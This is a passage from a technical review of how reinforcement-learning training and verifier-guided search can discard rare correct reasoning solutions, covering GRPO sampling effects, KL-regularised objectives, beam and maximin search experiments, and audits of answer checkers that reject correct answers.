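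(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

With μ = 0.83 and τ = 0.03, the probability that a group updates the model without including the k route is 27% at N = 2, 62% at N = 8, 38% at N = 32 and 2% at N = 128. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the k route. Medium-sized groups, which are common because sampling takes a lot of compute, are the most likely to update the model without it.

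Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of the correct outputs that were sampled can lower the probability of those that weren't. Plyusov and colleagues show that this can happen even in a training step that raises the total probability of correct outputs. They also simulated a model with 128,000 possible outputs, 10,000 of them correct. Total correct probability rose at every group size (the number of outputs sampled at a time), but at intermediate sizes, the correct outputs that became less likely had initially held most of the correct probability. They caution against applying the simulation's exact group sizes to language models.

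### Chance or a pull towards the commonest solution

A rare correct solution loses a little probability from each of the many groups that don't include it and gains more from each of the few that do. Whether these changes cancel out depends on how an update moves probabilities, which researchers model in two ways.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, use an equation from evolutionary biology in which each output grows in proportion to its probability and its advantage over the average. Under GRPO, all correct outputs in a group have the same advantage, so on average their ratios don't change. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, instead apply ordinary gradient steps to the logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. In their model, an output's expected step is larger the more probable it already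 is. The expected change in the log of the ratio between two correct solutions is

η · A⁺ · K · (π(y₁) − π(y₂)),

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ the advantage of a correct answer and K the group size. The commoner solution pulls ahead, and its lead makes the next step larger. Rad and colleagues also find that the commonest correct solution eventually takes over.

The two calculations predict opposite changes on the fraction problem. Suppose training raises accuracy from 83% to 98.3%. Under the evolutionary equation, the k route's share rises from 3% to about 3.6%. Under average gradient steps on the logits, with all wrong answers treated as a single output, it falls to about 1.1%. Neither calculation describes a language model exactly, because a step that favours one solution in a language model also affects similar ones.

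Chance can remove a solution even if the average change is zero. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show that finite batches add the same kind of noise as the Wright–Fisher model, which geneticists use for the random spread and loss of gene variants. If only chance acted on the two correct routes and training continued long enough, the k route would take over in 3.6% of runs and disappear in the rest. A developer who trains one model would very probably lose it, even though there is no bias against it on average across runs. The noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so larger batches slow the loss.

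*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that chance alone is unlikely to determine how a model's use of different strategies changes during training. GRPO weights each output by how much its probability has changed since the model generated it. These weights vary continuously, so the probability that two strategies have exactly equal average advantages is zero. But the proof doesn't show that the difference is large or that it favours the more common strategy.

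Lochab and colleagues call the final stage "irreversible pruning". Once a solution's probability is far below 1/K, groups almost never contain it, so training can almost never reward it. "Irreversible" is slightly too strong, since a rare sample could still raise the solution's probability again. But at a probability of one in 10,000, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight would contain the solution, and many training runs never sample that many groups for a single problem.

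### Whether the objective already asks for collapse

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that better sampling wouldn't restore variety, because the optimum itself lacks it. They call a target distribution multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability. Common objectives don't produce such a target when rewards differ and β, the weight on the KL penalty, is small, because the highest-reward output then gets nearly all the probability. They also don't produce one when rewards are equal but the starting model gives one answer much higher probability than the others, because the target keeps that imbalance. In the 2026 conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they say this holds regardless of the optimisation algorithm.

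The argument is convincing for learned scorers, which rarely give two good answers exactly the same score. For a perfect verifier, whether the argument holds depends on how collapse is defined. A target that keeps the x and k routes at a ratio of 80 to 3 fails the test, but the k route is no rarer among correct solutions than before training.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues also points to causes beyond the target. They trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single answer, in most cases 1, which the starting model was more likely to output. A very strong initial bias could explain the runs that settled on 1. Chance in sampling can explain a run that settled on 2, but the target can't, because equal rewards never favour the less likely answer.

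*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the objective. It argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes it. Lochab and colleagues set β to 0 and find that any model that always answers correctly is optimal, whether it uses one method or fifty. The sampling and updates determine which of these models training reaches. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generation, attributes collapse to both the objective and sampling from the current model.

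Under all of these accounts, rewarding correctness alone does nothing to restore a rare correct solution, but each implies a different way to prevent its loss. If chance is the main cause, larger groups should help, and repeated runs should sometimes settle on different solutions. If the gradient steps favour common solutions, larger groups won't remove that bias, and nearly every run should settle on the same solution. If the scorer's rewards cause the loss, even perfect optimisation would lose the rare solution.

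Researchers also disagree about the KL penalty. The usual version, reverse KL, has a reputation for concentrating on a few outputs, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that other measures of distance would preserve more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues reply in effect that forward KL, like reverse KL, preserves the starting ratios when rewards are equal. When rewards are unequal, however, their formula for forward KL gives a target that changes the ratios less. If the k route has a reward of 0.5 and the x route has a reward of 1, at β = 0.1, the ratio of k to x falls by a factor of about 7 under forward KL and 148 under reverse KL. The same β may not mean the same strength in both, but the choice of penalty clearly can matter.

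Chen and colleagues ask when training stops being useful. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8. At that rate, 256 attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer, so further training on the problem can't noticeably improve coverage, but it can still narrow the model's solutions. The estimate is rough, because a problem with a true success rate of 0.1% also occasionally produces one success in eight, and its coverage over 256 attempts is only 23%.

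### Corrections and their assumptions

Differential smoothing, which Gai and colleagues propose, subtracts γ · ln π_ref(y) from the reward of correct solutions. Because the logarithm of a probability is negative, this raises the reward, and raises it more for rarer solutions. At the optimum, a correct solution's probability is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 − γ/β). With γ = β/2, the 80-to-3 ratio becomes about 5 to 1, and the k route makes up 16% of correct solutions. With γ = β, the two routes are equally likely. For wrong solutions, the method lowers the reward of improbable ones, which leaves less probability for errors.

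The usual alternative is an entropy bonus, which rewards variety in all outputs and so also encourages varied mistakes. Gai and colleagues found that the bonus lowered pass@8 by 9.0% on a logic puzzle with an average of 1.5 correct solutions per problem. On Countdown, an arithmetic game with an average of 15.7, it raised pass@8 by 3.4%. Their own method, differential smoothing, improved on GRPO in both single-attempt accuracy and coverage over 64 attempts on five mathematics benchmarks. Their theorem comparing differential smoothing with the entropy bonus appears to contain a misprint. They measure concentration with σ, which is smaller when solutions are more varied, but the printed inequality gives differential smoothing the larger σ, which would mean its solutions are less varied.

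GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, adjusts the rewards of outputs above a quality threshold so that they all become equally likely in the target distribution. On the fraction problem at β = 0.1, it would give the x route a reward of 1 and the k route a reward of 1 + 0.1 · ln(80/3), or 1.33. MARA assumes that score differences above the threshold don't matter, so an excellent answer becomes no more likely than a barely acceptable one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead proposes dividing each reward by the output's current probability. Without a KL penalty, an output with twice the reward ends up twice as likely, which keeps some preference for better answers.

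Rewarding rare solutions more makes verifier errors more harmful, because a rare wrong answer that passes gets a large reward. These methods also depend on what counts as one solution. If a model can write the x route in 1,000 ways and the k route in ten, making all 1,010 texts equally likely gives the k route only about 1% of the probability.

Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for uneven probabilities among correct responses. They prove that if some correct solutions later stop working, a uniform distribution over all of them keeps the most probability, in the worst case, on the ones that still work. In their analysis of collapse, each "solution" stands for all texts that share a strategy, which avoids the counting problem but requires a way to recognise a strategy. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose penalising probability on pairs of similar solutions, so that many wordings of one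 method don't count as variety. This works only if the similarity measure rates the same argument in different words as similar.

*SAGE* keeps the KL penalty but changes the reference model to give more weight to less common approaches where the model is uncertain. This assumes that the model is uncertain because several approaches are plausible, but it can also be uncertain because it doesn't know how to continue.

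Other corrections reduce training on problems that the model already solves. Plyusov and colleagues multiply each group's advantages by (1 − the share of correct answers)^γ, so with γ = 1 a group with six correct answers out of eight has a quarter of its usual effect. Their method can't detect which rare solutions are missing and relies on the assumption that groups with many correct answers do the most to concentrate probability on common ones. Chen and colleagues direct training towards problems where coverage could still improve. A second correct method for a solved problem adds nothing to that measure, so their approach may spare the k route from further losses but doesn't reward it for being different.

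## Experiments that track when search discards every valid path

A search never finishes the partial solutions it prunes, so researchers have to finish them separately to find out whether any were valid. Yu and colleagues did this for two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. Either an outcome value model or a process reward model (PRM) guided the search.

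They compared the search's coverage with that of repeated sampling, in which the generator writes the same number of complete solutions independently, without pruning.

### Search leads with one solution and trails with 32

On GSM8K, PRM-guided search had over 20 points more coverage than repeated sampling when each method returned one solution, but about 5 points less when each returned 32. On the hardest problems from outside the scorers' training distribution, again with 32 solutions, search trailed repeated sampling by 32.8 points when guided by the value model and by 39.1 when guided by the PRM.

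When each method produces only one solution, search does well because it chooses among several candidates at each step, while repeated sampling makes a single unguided attempt. But repeated sampling gains more from each extra attempt. If a generator solves a problem in 10% of attempts, 32 independent attempts include a correct one 97% of the time. If a search discards every valid path in a fifth of its runs on that problem, its 32 solutions include a correct one at most 80% of the time, because they all come from the same partial solutions that the search kept.

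Yu and colleagues used their test of 4 or 16 completions per candidate to separate search failures caused by selection from those caused by the generator. With the value model, selection caused 77.1% to 88.6% of the failures.

Selection failures became more common as valid paths became sparser. Random scoring errors alone would produce this pattern. Suppose a search keeps 32 of 256 candidates, and valid candidates score higher than invalid ones by an average of two standard deviations of the scoring noise. If only one candidate is valid, the search loses it about 20% of the time. If two are valid, it loses both 4% of the time, and if four are valid, it loses all of them 0.2% of the time. But if the four valid candidates share the same scoring error, the search still loses all of them about 20% of the time. Hard problems probably have both fewer valid paths and less reliable scores, so it's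 difficult to tell how much each contributes to the failures.

A valid path may also be labelled invalid because every completion tried from it fails. The search failure is then wrongly attributed to the generator if that path was the only valid candidate, or to selection if the path survived pruning. A generator can also reach the right answer from a flawed step, so some paths labelled valid may contain errors that the scorer correctly penalised.

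Search can discard a valid path that the scorer hasn't underrated, if the scorer overrates enough of the competing paths. *Know What You Don't Know*, a paper on PRM calibration, finds that even state-of-the-art PRMs tend to overestimate the chance that a partial solution will succeed, particularly when a smaller model has to finish it. Overrated wrong paths could explain many of the failures, even if the scorer has no bias against particular kinds of correct solution.

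### Few valid paths are not the same as unusual ones

Valid paths can be scarce without being unusual, as the trigonometry problem with its textbook identities shows. Conversely, Yu and colleagues' method records no failure if a search on the fraction problem drops the opening "2k/5k" and keeps one that uses x. To detect a bias against unusual solutions, a researcher would have to group each problem's valid candidates by solution method and compare the groups' survival rates.

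These measurements come from a 2025 preprint. The title of the journal version, *On the Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Beam Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2026), refers only to beam search, which is fair because other searches prune differently. Both generators are old and small by current standards. A stronger generator would write more valid paths for the same problems, so the search should discard all of them less often, although the same difficulty might arise on harder problems.

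Higher coverage also doesn't guarantee a better final answer. If only one of 32 answers is correct, the set is useful only if someone can identify that answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, argue that repeated sampling can improve accuracy indefinitely only if the verifier is perfect. An imperfect verifier may accept a wrong answer before it accepts a right one. Repeated sampling could therefore beat search by 5 points in coverage but lose much of that advantage when the same scorer picks one answer.

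### Accuracy when the system must pick one answer

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) compared final answers on 23 sets of mathematics problems. They used one generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the PRM developed for the same model family.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 8 samples correct | 79.8% | 82 |
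| Best-of-8, by score of the last step | 72.7% | 82 |
| Beam search, 4 survivors | 71.9% | 210 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

Beam search used about two and a half times as many tokens as best-of-8 and was slightly less accurate, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The larger loss came from selecting the final answer. The generator wrote at least one correct answer for 79.8% of problems, but best-of-8 returned a correct one for only 72.7%. Pruning did not cause that 7-point loss, since best-of-8 finishes every candidate before scoring it.

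Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-rated partial solution anywhere in the tree, did much worse than the other methods. It reached a final answer only 53% of the time, so its low accuracy is weak evidence about whether it discards valid paths. The average for Monte Carlo tree search is also misleading, because the method scored 31.7% on one science and mathematics benchmark where best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that benchmark, its average would be 73.0%, against 72.6% for best-of-8.

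Monte Carlo tree search may hold up well because it scores only finished solutions. It has the generator complete a path, then passes the solution's score back to the earlier steps. Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between PRM scores and final correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Scores also tracked correctness less well on problem sets that the PRM hadn't been trained on. Beam search therefore uses the least reliable scores for its early cuts, which remove the most possible continuations.

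Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 in greedy search also left accuracy about the same, while more than tripling the tokens. The tree searches returned slightly shorter solutions, averaging about 9 steps compared with 9.7 for best-of-8. The scorer may be discarding longer valid solutions, but shorter solutions may also be correct more often. Comparing survival rates for long and short correct solutions to the same problem would settle this.

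### The same search with two scorers

Dalal and colleagues tested how much the scorer matters by running the same beam search with two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. At beam width k, the search keeps the k paths with the best scores for the latest step, but at width 1 there is no selection.

The two scorers were Math-Shepherd, a PRM, and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the generator's own probabilities. Selecting for low perplexity favors the text that the generator is most likely to write.

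| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Of these experiments, the perplexity results come closest to directly testing whether search prunes unusual paths, because the scorer rates paths by how usual they are. Two generators became less accurate and the third stayed the same. But the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Improbable text is also often wrong, and Dalal and colleagues didn't measure how many of the discarded paths were both correct and unusual.

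Dalal and colleagues give one example from a biology question. The perplexity scorer rated a path leading to the wrong answer at −3.0405 and one leading to the right answer at −3.0496, and the search dropped the right one over a difference of 0.009. The top two scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44.3% of 2,770 selections in that subject. They also examined 25 questions that the generator answered correctly at width 1 and incorrectly at width 4, and found that the wrong path consistently had the better score. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search that maximises a score tends to return higher-scoring paths whether or not they are correct.

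With the PRM, all three generators did best at width 4. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' results, because the baseline here was a single unguided attempt, which search also beat easily in their experiment. At width 4, the search scores up to 16 candidates at every step, so best-of-16 would have been a more demanding baseline. The theory behind the experiment predicts that performance falls beyond some width, but no such decline appeared with the PRM. Wider beams would have taken too long to test, since one subject with one random seed already took about a week on a single A100 data-centre processor.

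### Trying to predict when the scorer is wrong

If scorers are least reliable on unfamiliar paths, a search could try to detect those paths and treat them more carefully. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tests this idea by training a second model to predict when the PRM's scores are unreliable. The search then generates more continuations at the uncertain points.

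The second model predicted the PRM's errors well on held-out data similar to its training data, but this didn't improve the search. With generators trained to follow instructions, the method only matched ordinary beam search. With generators trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), it made results worse as the compute budget grew. The proposed explanation is that search leads to partial solutions unlike those in the training data, and both the PRM and the second model are unreliable on them. Extra continuations at an uncertain point may also create more wrong candidates that happen to score highly.

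Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, report better results with a different method of almost the same name. They score each candidate several times while randomly switching off parts of the PRM, and use the variance of the scores to measure uncertainty. The search rescores promising but uncertain candidates, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning allocates the budget. They report higher accuracy than other guided methods on MATH-500 and on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition for secondary-school students. They used Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 generators, so the two studies' results may differ because of the generators as well as the methods.

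In their main example, the PRM gave a wrong step 0.85 and a correct step 0.76. The wrong step's score had a variance of 0.032, compared with 0.001 for the correct one, so the uncertainty estimate exposed the mistake. Penalizing uncertain scores would have helped here because the wrong step was the unfamiliar one. But like pessimistic best-of-N, it would also penalize a correct solution that used an unfamiliar method.

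Song and colleagues also prove that accounting for uncertainty slows the growth of search errors. Their rule adds an uncertainty bonus to each score, but in the theorem the bonus is the same for every candidate at a given step, so it doesn't affect how they rank. The improvement comes from averaging more scores, and the proof assumes that the average equals the true value. If a PRM consistently underrates an unusual method, that assumption fails and more averaging won't correct the score.

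### Changing which candidates survive

When a new selection rule improves results with the same generator and scorer, the old rule must have been discarding something useful. Researchers have tried several such changes.

Yu and colleagues tested stochastic selection, which changes only how the search chooses the surviving candidates. It draws them at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be drawn. This improved accuracy at the selection stage, which supports their diagnosis that strict ranking cuts valid paths, although better selection at individual steps doesn't guarantee an equal gain in final answers.

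An unusual route would still be unlikely to survive. Suppose seven openings that use x score 0.85 each, one opening with 2k/5k scores 0.30, and the search draws two survivors in proportion to their scores. Strict ranking always drops the k opening, while the random draw keeps it about 10% of the time. If each survivor then gets four continuations and the scores stay the same, the k route survives four more rounds in about 1% of runs. Drawing survivors with equal probability would raise this to about 14%, but would also keep many more wrong paths.

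Yu and colleagues' other remedy scores rollouts instead of unfinished work. The generator completes each candidate, the verifier scores the completed solution, and the search uses that score to choose which candidates to keep. This also improved accuracy at the selection stage, which fits Cinquin and colleagues' finding that PRM scores are more reliable near the end of a solution. However, the same verifier scores the completed solutions, so it can still underrate an unusual method. A rollout can also fail because the generator seldom completes a valid path correctly, and even a perfect verifier would then give that candidate a low score.

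A search can also prune less often. The search in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores the candidates, keeps the best, and extends each survivor for several steps without checking. It then generates alternative next steps and scores again. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a small PRM, checking every third step gave a peak accuracy on MATH-500 about 4% higher than checking every step. It reached about 88% with a quarter of the compute that checking every step needed to reach 87.5%.

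Fewer cuts may help partly because they give the search fewer chances to lose every valid path. If each cut has a 97% chance of leaving at least one valid path, a search with 10 cuts still has one 74% of the time, compared with 40% for a search with 30. Less frequent checks also leave more compute for a wider beam, so the improvement doesn't come only from preserving valid paths.

### Maximin search

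Joo and Klabjan call their search, which avoids filling the beam with near-copies, maximin search. In their experiments, each round works as follows:

1. The generator writes four continuations of each of the m surviving paths.
2. The PRM scores each candidate by the average score of its steps.
3. The program compares the PRM's internal representations of the candidates and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1.
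4. It looks for the set of m candidates with the highest total score minus B · √S, where S is the sum of the similarities between all selected candidates, including each with itself.
5. It starts from a partly random selection of good candidates, then swaps others in while this improves the total, up to 30 swaps.

B sets how much score the search will give up for variety. When m = 2, two identical candidates have S = 4 and a penalty of 2B, while two completely dissimilar ones have S = 2 and a penalty of 1.41B. The search therefore prefers a dissimilar candidate to a duplicate only if its score is less than 0.59B below the duplicate's. With larger beams, this maximum difference can approach B.

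On MATH-500, with a budget of 16 paths, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 72.4% with ordinary PRM-guided beam search, 75.2% with best-of-16, and 76.8% with maximin search. With 64 paths, Phi-3.5-mini scored 66.4% with ordinary search, 65.8% with best-of-64, and 70.2% with maximin search. Maximin search added almost no running time. On GSM8K, where Phi-3.5-mini already scored 91.4% with ordinary search, maximin search was slightly worse at 91.2%.

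Joo and Klabjan report an average relative improvement of 17–35%, but their results table gives averages between 3% and 28%. They also say that Phi-3.5-mini improved from 6.7% to 13.3% on the 2024 AIME with 64 paths, while the table shows a rise from 7.8% to 8.9%, or one more correct answer in 90 attempts. The largest relative gains come from AIME, where each test has only 30 problems, so the MATH-500 gains are better evidence.

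They also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 problems. With a moderate amount of noise, ordinary search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. This shows that maximin search is less affected by independent errors, but the experiment didn't test a bias against a whole method.

How much maximin search would help an unusual solution depends on B. At B = 0.1 and m = 2, the search would keep the k opening instead of a duplicate x opening if the k opening scored 0.05 lower, but not if it scored 0.55 lower. At B = 1, the search could keep the k opening in both cases. But on the same 100 problems, a fixed B of 0.1 gave 78% accuracy, while B = 1 gave 74%. Joo and Klabjan's preferred rule, which reached 79%, adjusts B to each problem and step, so it may sometimes allow larger score differences.

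Maximin search, like Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's training penalty, depends on how it measures similarity. The measure may treat an x solution and a k solution as alike if they share most of their text. Archives that store solutions by kind deal with this by defining the kinds in advance.

### Where guided search still wins

Guided search is most useful when the budget is small or the generator is weak. Chen and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B, which had no special training in mathematics, did best on MATH-500 when the PRM checked every step. Frequent checks were also safer at very low budgets, even for stronger generators. In Dalal and colleagues' experiment, the weakest generator, Mistral-7B, gained the most from the PRM. Cinquin and colleagues' greedy search with six candidates per step used about a third fewer tokens than best-of-8 and was only 1.1 points less accurate.

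Search can also find solutions that independent attempts miss. On the 2024 AIME, one of Cinquin and colleagues' beam searches solved 9 of the 30 problems. Eight independent samples contained a correct answer for only 7, so best-of-8 couldn't have matched the beam search even with a perfect verifier. The gap is only two problems, though, and beam search generally used more tokens.

A more accurate scorer would make pruning safer. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that search is orders of magnitude more efficient with a perfect verifier than with a learned process reward model (PRM). In the paper's own small experiments, PRMs judged complete solutions better when trained on more data, but remained well behind a perfect verifier.

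The evidence is less favourable for reasoning models, which write long solutions and often correct themselves. *Reasoning Is Not a Race* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that PRM-guided beam search didn't consistently beat methods without a PRM on long reasoning. The expected quality of steps either rose and then fell or declined throughout. The researchers then tried stopping the search when the PRM's scores suggested that quality had peaked, and this did better than both ordinary guided search and the methods without a PRM. Together with the workshop result on RLVR-trained generators, these findings suggest that a stronger generator doesn't by itself make step-by-step pruning more reliable.

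## Audits of verifiers on answers known to be correct

In an audit, researchers give a verifier finished answers already known to be correct and count how many it rejects. This avoids having to estimate which discarded paths were valid, as researchers who study search must do. The share of answers the verifier accepts is its recall, and the share it rejects is its false-negative rate. Researchers can also sort the answers by type to see whether the verifier rejects some types more often than others.

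An audit is only as reliable as the evidence that its answers are correct. Some auditors construct answers that are correct by design. Others collect model-written answers and have a stronger model, a person or both judge whether each is correct.

### Rewriting answers without changing their meaning

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) took 4,990 reference answers to mathematics questions and rewrote them without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. A checker that rejects such a rewrite is provably wrong, so nobody has to judge individual cases. Xin also tested wrong answers and forms outside a checker's stated scope, collecting a total of 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. The acceptance rates below come from about 114,000 of them. LaTeX is a notation for typesetting mathematical formulas.

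| Checker | Correct rewrites accepted | Accepted when the reference answer came from a real dataset |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Cascade that compares text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% |

Xin generated 2,000 of the reference answers because some forms are rare in the datasets. Without these generated answers, the gap between the best and worst checkers shrinks from 41 points to 31, and the top two swap places. Each checker is scored only on the forms it claims to handle, so the rates also cover slightly different sets of rewrites. For a more direct comparison, three of the checkers judged 15,704 changes to whitespace and punctuation. Math-Verify rejected 50.0% of them when reading plain expressions and 37.2% when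 reading LaTeX, while the string normaliser rejected 4.4%.

Whitespace and punctuation changes caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures in its LaTeX setting, but they also made up half of its tests. It rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets and intervals, about the same rate as for whitespace and punctuation changes, though only 634 tests covered sets and intervals. These make up just 0.1% of answers in the datasets, so the checker does frequently reject a rare form of answer.

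The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite that it could parse. All its failures were parsing errors, and it returned no verdict on any of the 2,062 unreduced fractions. A training program that gives no reward when a verdict is missing would treat these correct answers as if the checker had rejected them.

These failures all concern how an answer is written, so a solution to the fraction problem that ends in "14." can fail in either way.

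### Checking answers that models wrote

Models don't produce all of Xin's rewrites equally often. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on answers that models had actually written to questions from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

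On answers from a strong reasoning model, recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, depending on the checker and the dataset. Math-Verify rejected between 5% and 12% of correct answers. In Xin's rewriting audit, the same library's default setting rejected 20%. Xin describes the audit as a lower bound on the errors checkers make with real outputs, but it probably overstates them for Math-Verify, because models add stray punctuation less often than Xin did.

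Recall was much lower on a set of general questions that included physics and finance, where the three checkers accepted 35%, 47% and 58% of correct answers. Nearly everything they accepted was right, so almost all their errors were rejections of correct answers.

Huang and colleagues say that notable failures occur when answers are more diverse or "fall into long-tail distributions". To support this, they compare datasets and generators, not common and rare answers to the same question. For example, Math-Verify's recall was lower on answers from stronger models, which they attribute to complex questions that only those models solve. But a long formula can be hard to match even if every solver would write it the same way.

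One of their examples does suggest how a solution's method could affect its chance of passing. The problem is to count the points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon intersect inside it, if no three diagonals meet at one point. The reference answer is C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose four corners. A model wrote n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, which is equal, and the checker rejected it. Someone who notices that each set of four corners gives one intersection would naturally write C(n, 4), while someone who multiplies out a longer count might write the product. So a checker that never reads the working could still reject correct answers from one method more often than from another.

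A language model can recover many of these answers. Huang and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, and it recognised 59% of the correct ones on average. A smaller model trained for verification recognised 86%. Many of the rejected answers were evidently not hard to recognise for a reader who could convert, say, π/4 to 45°.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, audited a checker's rejections on a much larger scale. A reasoning model answered more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and a widely used rule-based checker rejected 226,000 of the responses that were in the required format. Two language models then reviewed the rejected responses and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one error.

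In *TinyV*, 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that were correct, although the abstract describes the figure as a share of all model-generated responses. The checker rejected a much smaller share of the correct responses. Four attempts at each of 250,000 problems make a million responses, so if the checker rightly accepted nearly all the others, it rejected about 10% of the correct ones. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because some responses were not in the required format and the researchers counted an answer as correct only when both models agreed.

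The most common cause of these errors was ordinary language in the reference answer or the response. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. As in Xin's audit, most of the known causes involve how an answer is expressed.

### Correct answers to hard problems

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge, without reference answers, one another's solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it, and where possible gave each verifier equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

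Verifiers recognised correct solutions less often as problems became harder. Rejection rates for correct responses in this work ranged from 0.6% in the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% in the hardest, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors.

The verifiers often wrote their own solution and compared it with the one they were judging. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five balls, each ball a different colour. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up the same if Bob picks either of the two matching balls among his six, so the probability is 1/3. A small model reached this answer, and GPT-4o marked it wrong. On hard problems, the verifier's own answer contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct solution.

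Correct answers to hard problems are rare among the models' attempts, so these verifiers reject rare correct answers more often. But a rare answer can come from an ordinary method, as with the trigonometry problem. If a verifier solves the fraction problem correctly and only compares results, it accepts 14 from either route. If it gets 7, it rejects 14 from both, and drawing more solutions doesn't help. Comparing results would put unusual answers at a disadvantage when a question has several correct answers, such as a request for an example of a function with some property. The problems in this study each had one reference answer.

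The high rejection rate on hard problems may also reflect some justified rejections. Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the reference. Some of their problems were multiple-choice, where a model can reach the right option through faulty reasoning.

### When a rejection depends on the cutoff

Reward models give scores, so an auditor must choose a cutoff below which an answer counts as rejected. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) set it at zero in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. They took correct answers to school arithmetic problems and made half of them wrong by altering numbers. AceMath-7B-RM, an NVIDIA reward model for mathematics, rejected 39.2% of the correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of the wrong ones.

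The 39.2% depends heavily on the cutoff. In a model trained on comparisons, zero has no special meaning, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. If correct and wrong answers both had Gaussian scores with the same spread, these two error rates would put the averages about 2.3 standard deviations apart, and a correct answer would outscore a wrong one about 95% of the time. A lower cutoff could reduce the share of correct answers rejected to about 12%, but would raise the share of wrong answers accepted to about the same level. Best-of-N uses no cutoff, so it could work well with this scorer.

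The test answers may also differ from those the scorer is normally used on. El Mansouri and colleagues appear to have used the dataset's own solutions, which people wrote, whereas developers usually train scorers on solutions written by models. Some of the rejections could therefore be due to unfamiliar style, which would be direct evidence of a bias against unusual text, but the experiment had no model-written correct answers for comparison. The altered numbers may also be easier to spot than the errors models make on their own, in which case 2.0% is too low.

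### Familiar text at equal correctness

Preference reward models can learn a bias towards familiar text from the people who rate responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias and says it causes part of the loss of variety after preference training. The guide describes it as a problem in the data, so a better training algorithm wouldn't remove it.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence from a 2025 study. Raters tended to prefer responses that were more probable under a base model (one without preference training), even when the responses were matched on correctness. A reward model that estimated these preferences perfectly would reproduce the bias.

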